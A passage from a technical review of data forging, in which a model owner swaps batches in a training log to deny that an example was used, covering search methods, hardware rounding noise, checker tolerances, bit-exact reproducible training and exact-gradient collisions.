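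Recent methods try to match updates from more than one point in training. *GRACE* (2026) selects data for language models and updates the selection during training, because a fixed subset often becomes a poor match as the model changes. *GLOBE* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) keeps the subset fixed but chooses it using each example's gradients at several checkpoints. With 10% of CIFAR-10, GLOBE averaged 86.6% accuracy across five model designs, compared with 61.2% for CRAIG and 60.1% for GRAD-MATCH. Training on the full dataset gave 94.8%. The comparison with CRAIG may be unfair, because Liu and colleagues treat it as selecting from a single checkpoint, while its creators updated the subset during training.

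Even GLOBE falls well short of training on the full dataset for harder problems. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, it reached 50.3% accuracy with a tenth of the data, compared with 69.2% for training on all of it. Forging avoids part of this difficulty because a forger can choose a new batch for every step, while a fixed subset has to work for the whole run.

### Synthetic examples

Dataset condensation creates a small set of synthetic examples, instead of selecting existing ones, to train a model about as well as the original dataset would. According to *Enabling On-Device Learning via Experience Replay with Efficient Dataset Condensation* (2024), researchers first treated this as a learning-to-learn problem and later turned to matching gradients and other quantities.

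*Delving into Effective Gradient Matching for Dataset Condensation* (2022) describes the original gradient-matching algorithm. The algorithm compares the gradients of real and synthetic examples class by class, adds up the distances, and adjusts the synthetic examples to reduce the total. It then updates the network and repeats the process, so that the synthetic data stays useful as the parameters change.

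*Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022) partly explains why matching gradients works better than matching features, the network's internal responses to an image. Matching gradients is roughly the same as matching local features, with more weight on those that affect the loss most.

By 2025, gradient matching was one of several established approaches. *DAM* (2025) also lists matching feature distributions and matching whole training trajectories, and notes that feature distribution matching arose partly because gradient matching requires a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues add that synthetic examples can be hard to interpret and may work poorly with model designs other than the one used to create them.

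Synthetic data can also harm a model. Besides reordering MNIST, Li and colleagues created images whose gradients resembled those of a damaged model. Adding 200 of them, all labeled with the same digit, lowered accuracy after five epochs from about 96% to 86–88% for most digits, even though the trainer shuffled the data. Their procedure compared only the directions of the gradients, not their lengths, so a synthetic batch with a perfect score could produce a step of the wrong size and miss a recorded checkpoint by a wide margin.

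## How close does a search through the remaining data come?

Thudi and colleagues followed their theorem with an experiment. They picked a training image, searched the other images for batches that would reproduce the updates that had used it, and reported matching errors of about 10⁻⁶ for batches of 1,000. These errors are surprisingly small for the kind of search they describe.

### The formal definition of forging

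The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, with the same starting parameters and update rule. Take every training log that D could produce without any error. A forging map converts each of these logs into a log for D′. It keeps all the checkpoints and replaces each batch Bₜ with a batch B′ₜ from D′, and every step must satisfy

$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - U(\theta_t, B'_t) \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

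If such a map exists, D′ forges D with tolerance ε. If D also forges D′, the two datasets are forgeable. An owner who wants to hide an example x* would choose D′ to be D with x* removed.

In the straight-line example, suppose D contains only batch A, D′ contains only batch B, and training lasts two steps. The first step matches exactly and the second differs by 0.0075, whichever batch replaces the other. The datasets are therefore forgeable for any ε of at least 0.0075, but not for ε = 0.

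For ε = 0, Thudi and colleagues prove that two datasets are forgeable exactly when they can produce the same sequences of parameters. Forging maps leave the checkpoints unchanged, so if the datasets are forgeable, any sequence that one can produce, the other can too. Conversely, if both can produce the same sequences, a map can send each log of D to a log of D′ with the same checkpoints. Datasets that lead to the same final models may not be forgeable, because they might get there through different checkpoints.

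This theorem is close to a restatement of the definition, and it does not help find such datasets. It does imply that if D is exactly forgeable with D′, and D′ with D″, then D is exactly forgeable with D″. The argument fails for a positive tolerance because a forged log contains small errors, and the definition guarantees substitutes only for logs without errors. Thudi and colleagues could not prove that the smallest workable ε behaves like a distance between datasets.

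A later paper on cryptographic proofs of unlearning, *zkUnlearner* (2025), defines forging as a game about a single batch. It compares gradients instead of parameters and lets the substitute have a different number of examples from the original. A larger substitute would reduce the typical distance between the two gradients by a factor of at most √2, because its random error shrinks but the original batch's error remains. A checker who knows the batch size would also notice the difference.

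### The search and its cost

The experiment used LeNet-5, with 61,706 parameters, and the 60,000 training images of MNIST. Training was plain SGD with η = 0.01. For a step whose batch contained the chosen image x*, the search had three stages:

1. Draw a pool of n images at random from the training set without x*.
2. Draw M random batches from the pool.
3. Compute the update for each batch from the recorded checkpoint, and keep the batch that lands closest to the recorded next checkpoint.

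Each search takes M batch gradients, so hiding u examples from a run of N epochs takes uNM if no two of them share a batch. That can easily be more than actually retraining without the examples, which takes one batch gradient per step. With batches of 1,000, an MNIST epoch has 60 steps, so hiding a single image takes more computation than retraining without it when M is above 60. With batches of 100, the threshold is 600.

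A forger can avoid most of this work by computing each pool image's gradient once and averaging the stored gradients in different combinations. For 200 candidate batches of 1,000 images from a pool of 5,000, this requires computing 5,000 gradients instead of 200,000. Storing the gradients is easy for LeNet-5 but would be a serious problem for a model with billions of parameters.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, also reduced the computation an owner needs to prepare a forged log for every training example. At each step, they split the training data into a few random groups and searched for one substitute batch per group that contained none of that group's examples. The forged log for any example in the group could then use that batch. They estimate that this and related shortcuts make the process about a thousand times as efficient, but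 their baseline runs a separate search for every example at every step. A fairer baseline would search only for examples in the original batch, since only those need a substitute. With batches of 100, 200 candidates per search and five groups, sharing substitutes then reduces the work from 20,000 gradients per step to 1,000, a factor of 20.

### The reported errors

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
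| Pools of up to 5,000 images, b = 1,000, 100 trials with random checkpoints and random x* | About 10⁻⁶ in every trial, slightly lower for larger pools |
| Batch sizes up to 5,000 | A steep fall until b = 1,000, then a slower one, reaching about 10⁻⁵ |
| Swapping single images in the best batch found, 100 models | A few percent lower, levelling off within ten swaps |
| All substitutes drawn from a fixed set of 1,000 images | Below 10⁻⁴ over the first five epochs |

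The experiments on pool size and batch size give inconsistent errors for the same network and learning rate. One gives 10⁻⁶ at b = 1,000, while the other gives about 10⁻⁵ for its largest batches. Different checkpoints or numbers of candidates might account for some of this gap, but Thudi and colleagues don't explain it. They use the lower figure in their summary of the results.

The weak effect of pool size fits the earlier estimate that extra candidates help little when gradients vary in many directions. Kong and colleagues likewise saw no improvement in the distance between models when they doubled the candidates for LeNet-5 from 200 to 400. The estimate predicts that doubling the candidates improves the distance by about 7% if batch averages vary in 10 directions and by less than 1% if they vary in 100.

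Swapping single images also takes more computation. If each of T − 1 rounds tests M possible swaps, the total rises from uNM to uNMT gradients. The early gains had to be small because, in a batch of 1,000, a typical swap moves the average by only about 3% of the distance between two independent batches. Ten such swaps could remove at most about a third of that distance, even if each moved the average straight toward the target. It is less clear why the gains stopped so early, with hundreds of images still available to swap. Perhaps few of the swaps the search tried moved the average in a useful direction.

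Given the result for the fixed set of 1,000 images, the owner could tell a much bolder lie and claim never to have used the other 59,000. But the owner would then have to replace nearly every batch in the log, not just those containing x*. Each of the 1,000 images would also appear about 60 times per epoch instead of once, which a checker could detect by counting.

Kong and colleagues checked how evenly their forged logs used the training images. The usage was closer to uniform than in some ordinary SGD logs, even when they removed 100 images from a single log. They never removed more than that from any log, though, so this result doesn't help an owner who wants to hide most of the dataset.

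### Why an error of 10⁻⁶ is hard to explain

Thudi and colleagues say that the error appears to fall as 1/b, and that this matches their Theorem 2 except for the exponents. The exponent matters because a 1/b trend would suggest that the substitute kept all but a fixed number of the original examples, while replacing the whole batch should give 1/√b.

The search as described draws entirely new batches. Two random batches of 1,000 from MNIST share only about 17 images, so the 1/√b rule should apply. Thudi and colleagues did not fit a curve to their results, and the batch size also affects which parameters training reaches, so the trend alone can't show whether the rule holds.

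The size of the error is a better test. The table shows how large σ, the typical spread of the per-example gradients, would have to be for an error of 10⁻⁶ at b = 1,000 and η = 0.01.

| Interpretation | Formula for the error | Implied σ | Implied σ² | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples replaced | ησ√(2/b) | 0.0022 | 0.000005 | 1/√b |
| One example replaced | √2ησ/b | 0.071 | 0.005 | 1/b |
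| All examples replaced, distance squared | 2η²σ²/b | 2.2 | 5 | 1/b |

A σ of 0.0022 would require an almost perfect classifier. When a classifier gets an image wrong, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, so the gradient for the output layer's bias terms alone has a length of at least 0.5. Each misclassified image therefore adds at least about 0.25 to the sum of squared gradient lengths. For σ² to be as low as 0.000005, the model could misclassify no more than about one training image in 50,000.

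Suliman and colleagues trained the same network on the same data with the same learning rate and reached an accuracy of 94–95%. If the network misclassifies 5% of the training images, σ is at least about 0.11, and two independent batches of 1,000 should typically give updates at least 5 × 10⁻⁵ apart, which is 50 times the reported error. Choosing the best of 10,000 candidates could reduce the difference to the reported error only if batch averages varied in about two directions, and with ten classes they almost certainly vary in more.

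The error of about 10⁻⁵ is easier to believe. If it applies to batches of 5,000, it implies a σ of 0.05. A model that misclassifies up to about 1% of its training images could have that σ.

The lower figure could arise if the search kept most of the original batch and replaced only x*, or if the reported numbers are squared distances. Either would also produce the 1/b trend. But the paper describes entirely new batches and an ordinary distance, so both explanations are guesses. Suliman and colleagues later found far larger errors when they replaced whole batches, which also suggests that 10⁻⁶ is not a reliable estimate for that task.

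### Examples with no good substitute, and what remained untested

Some examples are hard to replace no matter how long the search runs. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a simple classifier in which each example's gradient is a multiple of its input. Suppose x* is the only image with any ink in a certain pixel. Unless the model already predicts x* perfectly, the gradient of x* changes the weight for that pixel, and no other image's gradient does. The proof covers batches of one example. In a larger batch the mismatch remains, but averaging divides it by the batch size b, so it may be small enough to pass.

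Thudi and colleagues left larger batches and other domains, such as language models, to future work. Kong and colleagues then tested two image classifiers for CIFAR-10, with 1.49 million and 5.75 million parameters, and included common additions to SGD, such as momentum, which carries over part of the previous update. But they compared final models instead of single steps, so their figures don't show how closely each substitute matched the step it replaced. They also reported the squared distance divided by the number of parameters, which turns a distance of 10⁻³ between two LeNet-5 models into about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

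Neither group compared its matching errors with the reproduction error. Thudi and colleagues note that their figure of 10⁻⁶ excludes hardware noise, and they treat the figure as evidence that forging is practical because it is far below 1.

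## Can a substitute be told apart from hardware noise?

Suliman and colleagues made the missing comparison between the errors of substitute batches and hardware noise, which they measured as the distance between honest recomputations and the recorded checkpoint. Replacing a whole batch produced errors far above the noise, but replacing a single example sometimes produced errors close to it, especially when training used low-precision arithmetic.

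### Why honest recomputations differ

Training uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The computer rounds after every addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the last two first gives 0, because the format cannot represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504.

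Computing a batch gradient involves a huge number of sums. Training usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a sum across many parallel units and then combine the partial results. Splitting the sum differently can change the last digits of the total.

Parallel hardware alone doesn't vary the order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and getting identical bits every time. A more specific cause is auto-tuning, in which the software times several kernels (GPU programs that carry out the same operation in different ways) and uses the fastest. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for a popular training library, warns that noise in these timings can lead the software to select different kernels in different runs, even on the same machine. Suliman and colleagues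 treat auto-tuning as the main cause of reproduction error.

Some kernels also add each partial result as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition depends on which unit finishes first. According to PyTorch, this happens by default when one of its fast routines computes gradients for attention, the central operation in language models.

Deterministic settings can remove both effects on a single machine, but they often slow training and don't make different GPU models produce the same results. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that training still diverged between three GPU types with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. In another example from Badash and colleagues, multiplying two lists of four numbers pairwise and adding the products gives 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another.

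*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further differences between chips. A chip can compute a × b + c with one rounding or with two. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

### How large the noise is

Suliman and colleagues trained four models with a learning rate of 0.01 and saved every checkpoint. They then recomputed each step ten times from its original batch and reported the largest reproduction error, which favors a forger in the comparison.

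In float32, the standard 32-bit format, the reproduction error never exceeded about 10⁻⁶. It was largest for the transformer (the design behind most language models) with batches of 50. For LeNet-5 it was about 10⁻⁸. Varying the batch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the error by at most a factor of ten.

A distance of 10⁻⁸ is tiny even for float32, in which neighbouring numbers near 0.05 are about 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ apart. If seven of LeNet-5's 61,706 parameters were near 0.05 and each shifted to a neighbouring number, the total distance would be about 10⁻⁸. An honest recomputation on the same GPU therefore probably reproduces most parameters exactly. Batch size could matter so little because the learning rate shrinks rounding errors in the gradient by a factor of 100, leaving most too small to move a parameter to the next float32 number.

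Many trainers use mixed precision, which does part of the calculation in a 16-bit format to save time and memory. The table gives the largest reproduction errors for the two common 16-bit formats.

| Model and data | Parameters | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, census records (Adult) | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
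| Transformer, film reviews (IMDB) | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | not reported |
| VGGmini, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Bfloat16 stores three fewer bits of precision than float16, so its rounding is 2³ = 8 times coarser. The errors of the two image classifiers grew by almost exactly that factor.

Suliman and colleagues found no relation between model size and reproduction error in float32. The float16 errors rise with size, but the four models also differ in design and data, and four are too few to separate the causes. Extrapolating from these results to a model with billions of parameters would be risky.

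They also computed LeNet-5's steps on one GPU and recomputed them on another, using an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. The results were the same in both directions. The table is for float32 and batches of 100.

| Setting | Same GPU | Different GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-tuning on | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

The deterministic settings eliminated the error on the same GPU but made it ten times larger between GPUs. Perhaps the settings forced the two GPUs to use kernels that add numbers in less similar orders. Suliman and colleagues avoid naming a cause, because much of NVIDIA's software is closed source.

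### Substitutes compared with the noise

Suliman and colleagues produced substitutes using the random search of Thudi and colleagues and a later method that replaces each unwanted example with its nearest neighbour in the same class. The two methods performed similarly. The next table shows their matching errors as multiples of the largest reproduction error.

| Format | Whole batch replaced | One example replaced |
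|---|---|---|
| float32 | At least 10,000 | About 10 to nearly 100,000 (b = 2,000) |
| float16 | At least 10,000 | Varies widely (b = 100) |
| bfloat16 | About 100 | About 1 to 10 (b = 100) |

The whole-batch results fit the averaging rule. If the per-example gradients have a spread of σ = 1, the updates from two independent batches of 100 differ by about 1.4 × 10⁻³, which is 140,000 times LeNet-5's float32 noise. A random search barely narrows that gap, so a checker who knows the noise level would easily catch an owner who replaced whole batches this way.

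The gaps for float16 and bfloat16 aren't fully consistent. The matching error comes mainly from real differences between the gradients, so it should barely depend on the number format. Switching from float16 to bfloat16 raised the noise about eightfold for the image classifiers, which should narrow the gap by about a factor of ten rather than a hundred. Differences between the training runs might account for the rest. Even the smaller gap is wide enough to expose a whole-batch replacement.

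With σ = 1, replacing one example in a batch of 100 with a random one changes the update by about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. That is only about twice LeNet-5's bfloat16 noise, which reaches 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. The close match in bfloat16 is therefore due more to low numerical precision than to a careful search for a substitute.

Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing forging attacks are not stealthy, meaning that a checker with a well-chosen tolerance would catch them. This conclusion is strong for whole batches but weaker for single examples in low precision. The weaker case matters most for unlearning, because a request to delete one record usually concerns a single example in any given batch.

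The tests are also weak evidence about better searches. An owner could compute the gradient of every remaining example and pick the one whose gradient is closest to that of the example they want to hide. A 2024 workshop paper from the same group, *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think*, treated forging as an optimisation problem and found that simple gradient-based methods also left large errors, but more careful methods might leave smaller ones.

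### Why loss predicts the error and pixel distance doesn't

Because of the structure of the gradient, the model's loss on the replaced example predicted the matching error, while pixel distance did not. This suggests that the good single-example matches weren't due to lookalike images, even though MNIST digits look much alike within a class.

In a fully connected network, an example's gradient for the first layer's weights is the product xδᵀ. Here x is the input and δ is the error signal, which lists how strongly the loss would respond to a change in each of the layer's units. For two examples, the difference is

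$$x\delta^{T} - x'\delta'^{T} = (x - x')\,\delta^{T} + x'\,(\delta - \delta')^{T}$$

Pixel distance appears only in the first term, where δ multiplies it. If the model fits both examples well, both error signals are close to zero, so the whole difference is also close to zero, no matter how different the images are. If the model handles the two examples differently, the second term can be large even when the images look nearly the same.

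For example, suppose every image has a length of 9 when treated as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. If two very different images both have error signals of length 0.001, their first-layer gradients differ by at most 0.018. If the model fits one of two nearly identical images perfectly but has an error signal of length 0.5 on the other, their gradients differ by 4.5, which is 250 times that limit.

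Early in training, when many gradients are large, the remaining data may not contain a good replacement, meaning one whose gradient has a similar length and direction. Suliman and colleagues saw the same relation between loss and matching error in their transformer.

The early steps matter because a single unconvincing step can discredit the whole log. If each of the 200 substitutes in a 200-epoch run had a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance of all of them passing would be about 0.004%. A checker who replays only a sample of the steps loses much of this advantage, because the sample might miss the few bad ones.

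### Choosing the tolerance

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues argued in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) that a checker should accept no error at all. They reasoned that the computation is deterministic with the original hardware, software and random seeds, so any discrepancy points to cheating. They also proved that existing search methods could not produce a perfect match in the cases earlier papers had studied.

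Suliman and colleagues confirmed that the error can be zero under those conditions but consider the rule unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. They describe a checker who has an RTX 4090, measures a reproduction error of 10⁻⁸ on it and uses that as the tolerance. An honest owner who trained on a V100 could then submit a log with errors of up to 10⁻⁶, which the checker would reject.

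Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ fixes that problem but allows a forger 100 times as much error. Thudi and colleagues reported an error of 10⁻⁶ for their substitutes. If that figure were reliable, those substitutes would fail a check on the original GPU but could pass one that allows for different GPUs.

The extra room matters much more for single examples than for whole batches. Ignoring rounding in the recomputation, a swap of an example with gradient g for one with gradient g′ passes if (η/b)‖g − g′‖ is at most ε. The table shows the largest gradient difference that passes when η = 0.01.

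| Tolerance based on | ε | b = 100 | b = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32, same GPU | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| float32, different GPU, deterministic | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| LeNet-5 in bfloat16 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 13 |

In the first row, the forger needs a substitute whose gradient is almost the same as the original example's, unless both gradients are close to zero. In the last row, with batches of 2,000, any two examples whose gradients have lengths below 6.6 are interchangeable. If the model fits its data reasonably well, nearly every example in the dataset could meet that condition.

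In the LeNet-5 experiments, replacing whole batches produced errors at least 10,000 times the noise level of about 10⁻⁸, which puts them at about 10⁻⁴ or more. These replacements would still fail a check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. A checker can therefore be fairly lenient about hardware noise and still catch an owner who replaced most of the data.

The sensible approach is to measure the noise on the hardware and in the number format that the owner used, then set the tolerance just above it. The checker should not rely on the owner's description alone, because a dishonest owner benefits from naming a noisy combination of hardware and format. Someone who trained in float32 could claim to have used bfloat16 and ask for a tolerance thousands of times larger. The checker can test such a claim by replaying steps under the declared conditions, and Suliman and colleagues' figures show why this is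 worthwhile.

Badash and colleagues object to tolerances altogether. They argue that nobody has shown that hardware differences remain harmless when a malicious provider exploits them. The single-example results in bfloat16 support their concern.

### Noise in large models

Training a large model spreads the work over many GPUs, and each arrangement splits the sums differently. A checker with fewer GPUs than the owner can therefore get a different result, even if all the GPUs are the same type.

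In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this while training Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter language model, in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. They began on one GPU and changed the number of GPUs or the division of work every 40 steps. The loss of an ordinary 4-bit version diverged from that of an uninterrupted one-GPU run right after the first change. Within 200 steps, the difference reached 4.2% on educational web text and 3.0% on source code. A control run that stopped and restarted at the same points but stayed on one GPU matched the uninterrupted run exactly.

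Changing the GPU manufacturer had a larger effect. Losses on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs differed from the first step. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, with peaks of 13% and 20%.

These percentages measure differences in loss, whereas the reproduction errors above measure distances between parameters. Each run also continued from its own parameters, so small differences could grow for up to 200 steps, while a checker returns to the recorded checkpoint at each test. Still, the percentages suggest that a checker using a tolerance suited to small float32 classifiers would reject many honest logs from 4-bit training. Rhyner and colleagues found that 4-bit models are more sensitive than 16-bit ones to how they are split across GPUs. Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted tokens in MXFP4 as in bfloat16.

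### Removing the noise

Several groups have shown how the owner and the checker can get identical bits on different hardware. The checker can then demand zero error without rejecting an honest owner's log.

Srivastava and colleagues have both parties calculate in 64-bit precision and round intermediate results to 32 bits. This removes most discrepancies but fails when the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the parties were rounding to whole numbers, 2.4999 would become 2 and 2.5001 would become 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the checker copies those choices. The method exactly reproduced the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, across three types of NVIDIA GPU.

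The checker can also imitate the original chip. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs order and round their sums, then reproduced the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The owner doesn't have to change how they train, and the checker only needs to know which GPU the owner used. But the checker must also reproduce the other operations in a training step.

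Donaghy and colleagues instead fixed the order of every sum and standardised rounding and random numbers on all supported hardware. They used these operations to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, and released its data, code and checkpoints. Anyone can replay a training step on an NVIDIA GPU, a CPU or an Apple chip and compare the result bit for bit. Rhyner and colleagues put the running time of this method at 5.2 to 6.8 times that of ordinary bfloat16 training.

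CertiSum, the system that Rhyner and colleagues built, avoids much of this overhead by making the order of addition irrelevant. The products of 4-bit numbers are whole-number multiples of a common unit, and float32 can add whole numbers exactly as long as every partial total stays below 2²⁴. The system checks whether a sum is certain to stay below this limit and, if not, uses an exact method. Training runs matched bit for bit on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, regardless of how the number of GPUs changed. At the larger input sizes tested, each step took 12–61% longer than with ordinary 4-bit arithmetic.

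Developers also want reproducible training for their own reasons, such as finding bugs. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, as deterministic from end to end. That makes a zero-error check more realistic for models of this size, at least on the developer's own hardware.

Even a zero-error check depends on the format of the saved parameters. Near 0.05, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ apart. With a learning rate of 0.01, a parameter of that size changes only if its gradient is larger than about 0.012. If the trainer kept the parameters only in bfloat16, very different batches could leave most of them with the same bits. Mixed-precision training usually keeps a float32 copy of the parameters for this reason, and the checker needs that copy. In float32, two batches generally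 give a parameter the same new value only if their gradients for it agree to within about 4 × 10⁻⁷, and a substitute would have to match that closely for every parameter.

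## Can two different batches give exactly the same gradient?

To get past a checker who allows only for rounding, an owner would want a substitute batch whose average gradient is mathematically equal to the original's. Batches A and B are such a pair for the straight-line model. For neural networks, whether such a pair exists depends on how many examples the owner changes and which inputs and labels count as legitimate.

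### Changing one example

Suliman and colleagues prove that two different examples cannot have the same gradient in a fully connected classifier, where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They assume that each unit has a bias term (a number added to its weighted sum) and that labels are one-hot, meaning 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The argument is short:

1. The gradient for the first layer's bias terms is the error signal δ itself, so two examples with equal gradients have the same δ.
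2. The gradient for the first layer's weights is xδᵀ, where x is the input. If xδᵀ = x′δᵀ, then x = x′.
3. Equal inputs produce equal predicted probabilities p. The gradient for the last layer's bias terms is p − y, so the labels y are equal too.

The straight-line model works the same way. At w = 0.9 and c = −0.1, an example with gradient (1.4, 0.7) must have x = 1.4/0.7 = 2. The prediction there is 1.7, which is 0.7 too high, so the label is 1. Gradient inversion, the attempt to reconstruct private training data from gradients, relies on the same kind of calculation.

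The second step needs δ to be non-zero, a condition that the published proof leaves out. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. If every unit in the first layer outputs zero for some input, δ is zero and the prediction no longer depends on the input. Any two such inputs with the same label have identical gradients. A zero δ should be rare in a layer with hundreds of units. It cannot occur in a one-layer classifier because, rounding aside, the predicted probabilities never reach exactly 1.

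The one-hot condition also matters, because without it two different labels can give the same error signal for the same prediction. Suppose a classifier predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the correct label is (1, 0, 0). The error signal is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The label (1.7, 0.2, 0.1) gives the same error signal, because under the standard loss the error signal is the prediction times the sum of the label's entries, which is now 2, minus the label. A check that labels are one-hot would reject this second label.

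The theorem also covers one swap inside a larger batch. Dixit and colleagues point out that the shared examples cancel, so whether the batch gradients match depends only on the replacements. If the owner replaces one example, the old and new examples must have equal gradients for the batches to match, which forces the examples to be the same. A single swap was the easiest way to get a close match in the experiments, but it cannot give an exact one in these networks unless δ is zero. Otherwise, for an exact match, the owner has to change at least two examples so that their gradient differences cancel.

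The theorem does not cover convolutional networks such as LeNet-5. Their first layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, and the gradients from those positions are added together, so the total gradient determines the input less directly.

### Changing the inputs of a whole batch

With more examples to change, exact matches become possible. Suliman and colleagues keep the labels and add a perturbation to each input. Let the columns of X be the b inputs of the batch, each with d features, and let the columns of P be the perturbations. W holds the first layer's weights, with one column for each of its d₁ units. The rows of Δ are the examples' error signals in that layer. The new batch X + P has the same average gradient if

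$$W^{T}P = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\Delta = 0$$

Under the first equation, every unit's weighted sum stays the same for every example. So does everything the network computes after that point, including the predictions and the error signals, so the gradients for the bias terms and the later layers cannot change.

The first layer's weight gradient could still change, because it depends directly on the inputs. It equals XΔ/b, so the new inputs change it by PΔ/b, which is zero by the second equation.

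For example, suppose the first layer has a single unit with weights 1 and −1 for two pixels. Adding the same amount to both pixels leaves the weighted sum unchanged. If two examples have error signals of 0.5 and −0.25, the owner can add 0.1 to both pixels of the first example and 0.2 to both pixels of the second. The change in the gradient for each pixel's weight is proportional to 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0, so the gradient stays the same.

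P contains db unknown numbers. The first condition consists of d₁b equations and the second of d₁d. Since P = 0 always solves them, other solutions must exist when there are more unknowns than equations:

$$db > d_1(d + b)$$

This is Suliman and colleagues' Proposition 2. The table applies it to MNIST images, which have 784 pixels.

| Units in first layer, d₁ | Batch size, b | Unknowns | Equations | Solution guaranteed by the count |
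|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 25,088 | 6,528 | Yes |
| 100 | 114 | 89,376 | 89,800 | No |
| 100 | 115 | 90,160 | 89,900 | Yes |
| 784 | 10,000 | 7,840,000 | 8,454,656 | No |

When d₁ is at least d, the equations outnumber the unknowns at any batch size, because d₁b alone is already as large as db.

The count is slightly too strict because some of the equations repeat each other. Both conditions imply that WᵀPΔ = 0, so the count includes those d₁² equations twice. Working with the ranks of the matrices (the number of independent columns) gives the exact number of free choices:

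$$(d - \operatorname{rank} W)\,(b - \operatorname{rank} \Delta)$$

Neither rank can exceed d₁, so solutions exist whenever d and b are both larger than d₁. With 100 units, a batch of 101 is enough. Smaller batches can also work if their error signals are not all independent.

The formula also shows that this method usually fails when the first layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because W then usually has rank d and the only solution is P = 0. Other kinds of exact match are still possible. The straight-line model has one input and one non-zero weight, so no non-zero perturbation satisfies the first condition, but batches A and B still match because their labels differ as well as their inputs.

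Suliman and colleagues built such a batch for a network with 8 hidden units and 32 MNIST images. The matching error was about 10⁻⁷, five orders of magnitude below that of existing attacks. This error comes from rounding and would be zero in exact arithmetic. A checker who allowed a difference of 10⁻⁶ to account for different GPUs would accept this batch, although one who required identical bits would reject it.

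### Changing the labels as well

For a one-layer classifier, ignoring bias terms, the average gradient is G = XΔ/b, where X contains the inputs, Δ contains the error signals, and b is the batch size. One can construct another batch with the same gradient by choosing suitable error signals first, then solving for inputs that give G and labels that give those error signals. Suliman and colleagues state in Proposition 3 that if b is larger than the rank of G, infinitely many other batches have the same gradient, provided that inputs and labels can be any real numbers.

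Their method picks new error signals Δ′, solves X′Δ′ = bG for the new inputs, and then sets each label so that it produces the chosen error signal. The entries of each error signal must add up to zero, because predicted probabilities add up to 1 and the loss scales them by the sum of the label's entries. The published method also requires Δ′ to have at least the rank of G, but this doesn't guarantee a solution, because every row of G must also be a linear combination of the rows of Δ′. Choosing Δ′ with the highest possible rank ensures this.

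With ten classes, the zero-sum rule limits the rank of G to nine, so any batch of ten or more images meets the rank condition, however many pixels the images have.

The method can require labels that don't correspond to any class. Suppose the classifier predicts (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for one of the new inputs, and the chosen error signal is (0.4, −0.1, −0.3). The label must then be the prediction minus the error signal, (−0.2, 0.6, 0.6), which is not a class. To get a one-hot label, the owner would have to choose an error signal consistent with the classifier's prediction on an input that the method hasn't computed yet.

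### Why these batches make poor forgeries

Pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, and solutions to the equations rarely are. Suppose a unit has weights 0.731 and −0.292 for two pixels. Raising the first pixel by 292 and the second by 731 would leave the weighted sum unchanged, but no smaller whole-number change to the two would, and both increases are outside the allowed range. With 784 pixels there are many more combinations, but the changes must also leave the weighted sum of every other unit in the layer unchanged and cancel out when weighted by the error signals.

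The perturbation must also keep pixel values between 0 and 255, which is difficult because most of an MNIST image is black background, where pixels are already at 0 and can only go up. The owner can shrink a perturbation, since any multiple of a solution is also a solution, but a very small one disappears when the pixels are rounded to whole numbers. It would also leave the image looking the same, so it wouldn't help an owner who wants to hide the image.

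Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a solution that uses only legitimate pixels and labels, even for logistic regression. They conjecture that the task may be computationally infeasible. Some passages in their paper state this as fact, but the paper doesn't prove it. *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think* had already reached a similar view of logistic regression.

The conjecture may be weakest for very small networks. Finding small whole-number solutions to linear equations is hard in general, but good algorithms exist for cases with few equations and many unknowns. Suliman and colleagues do not report trying them.

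### What an exhaustive search can show

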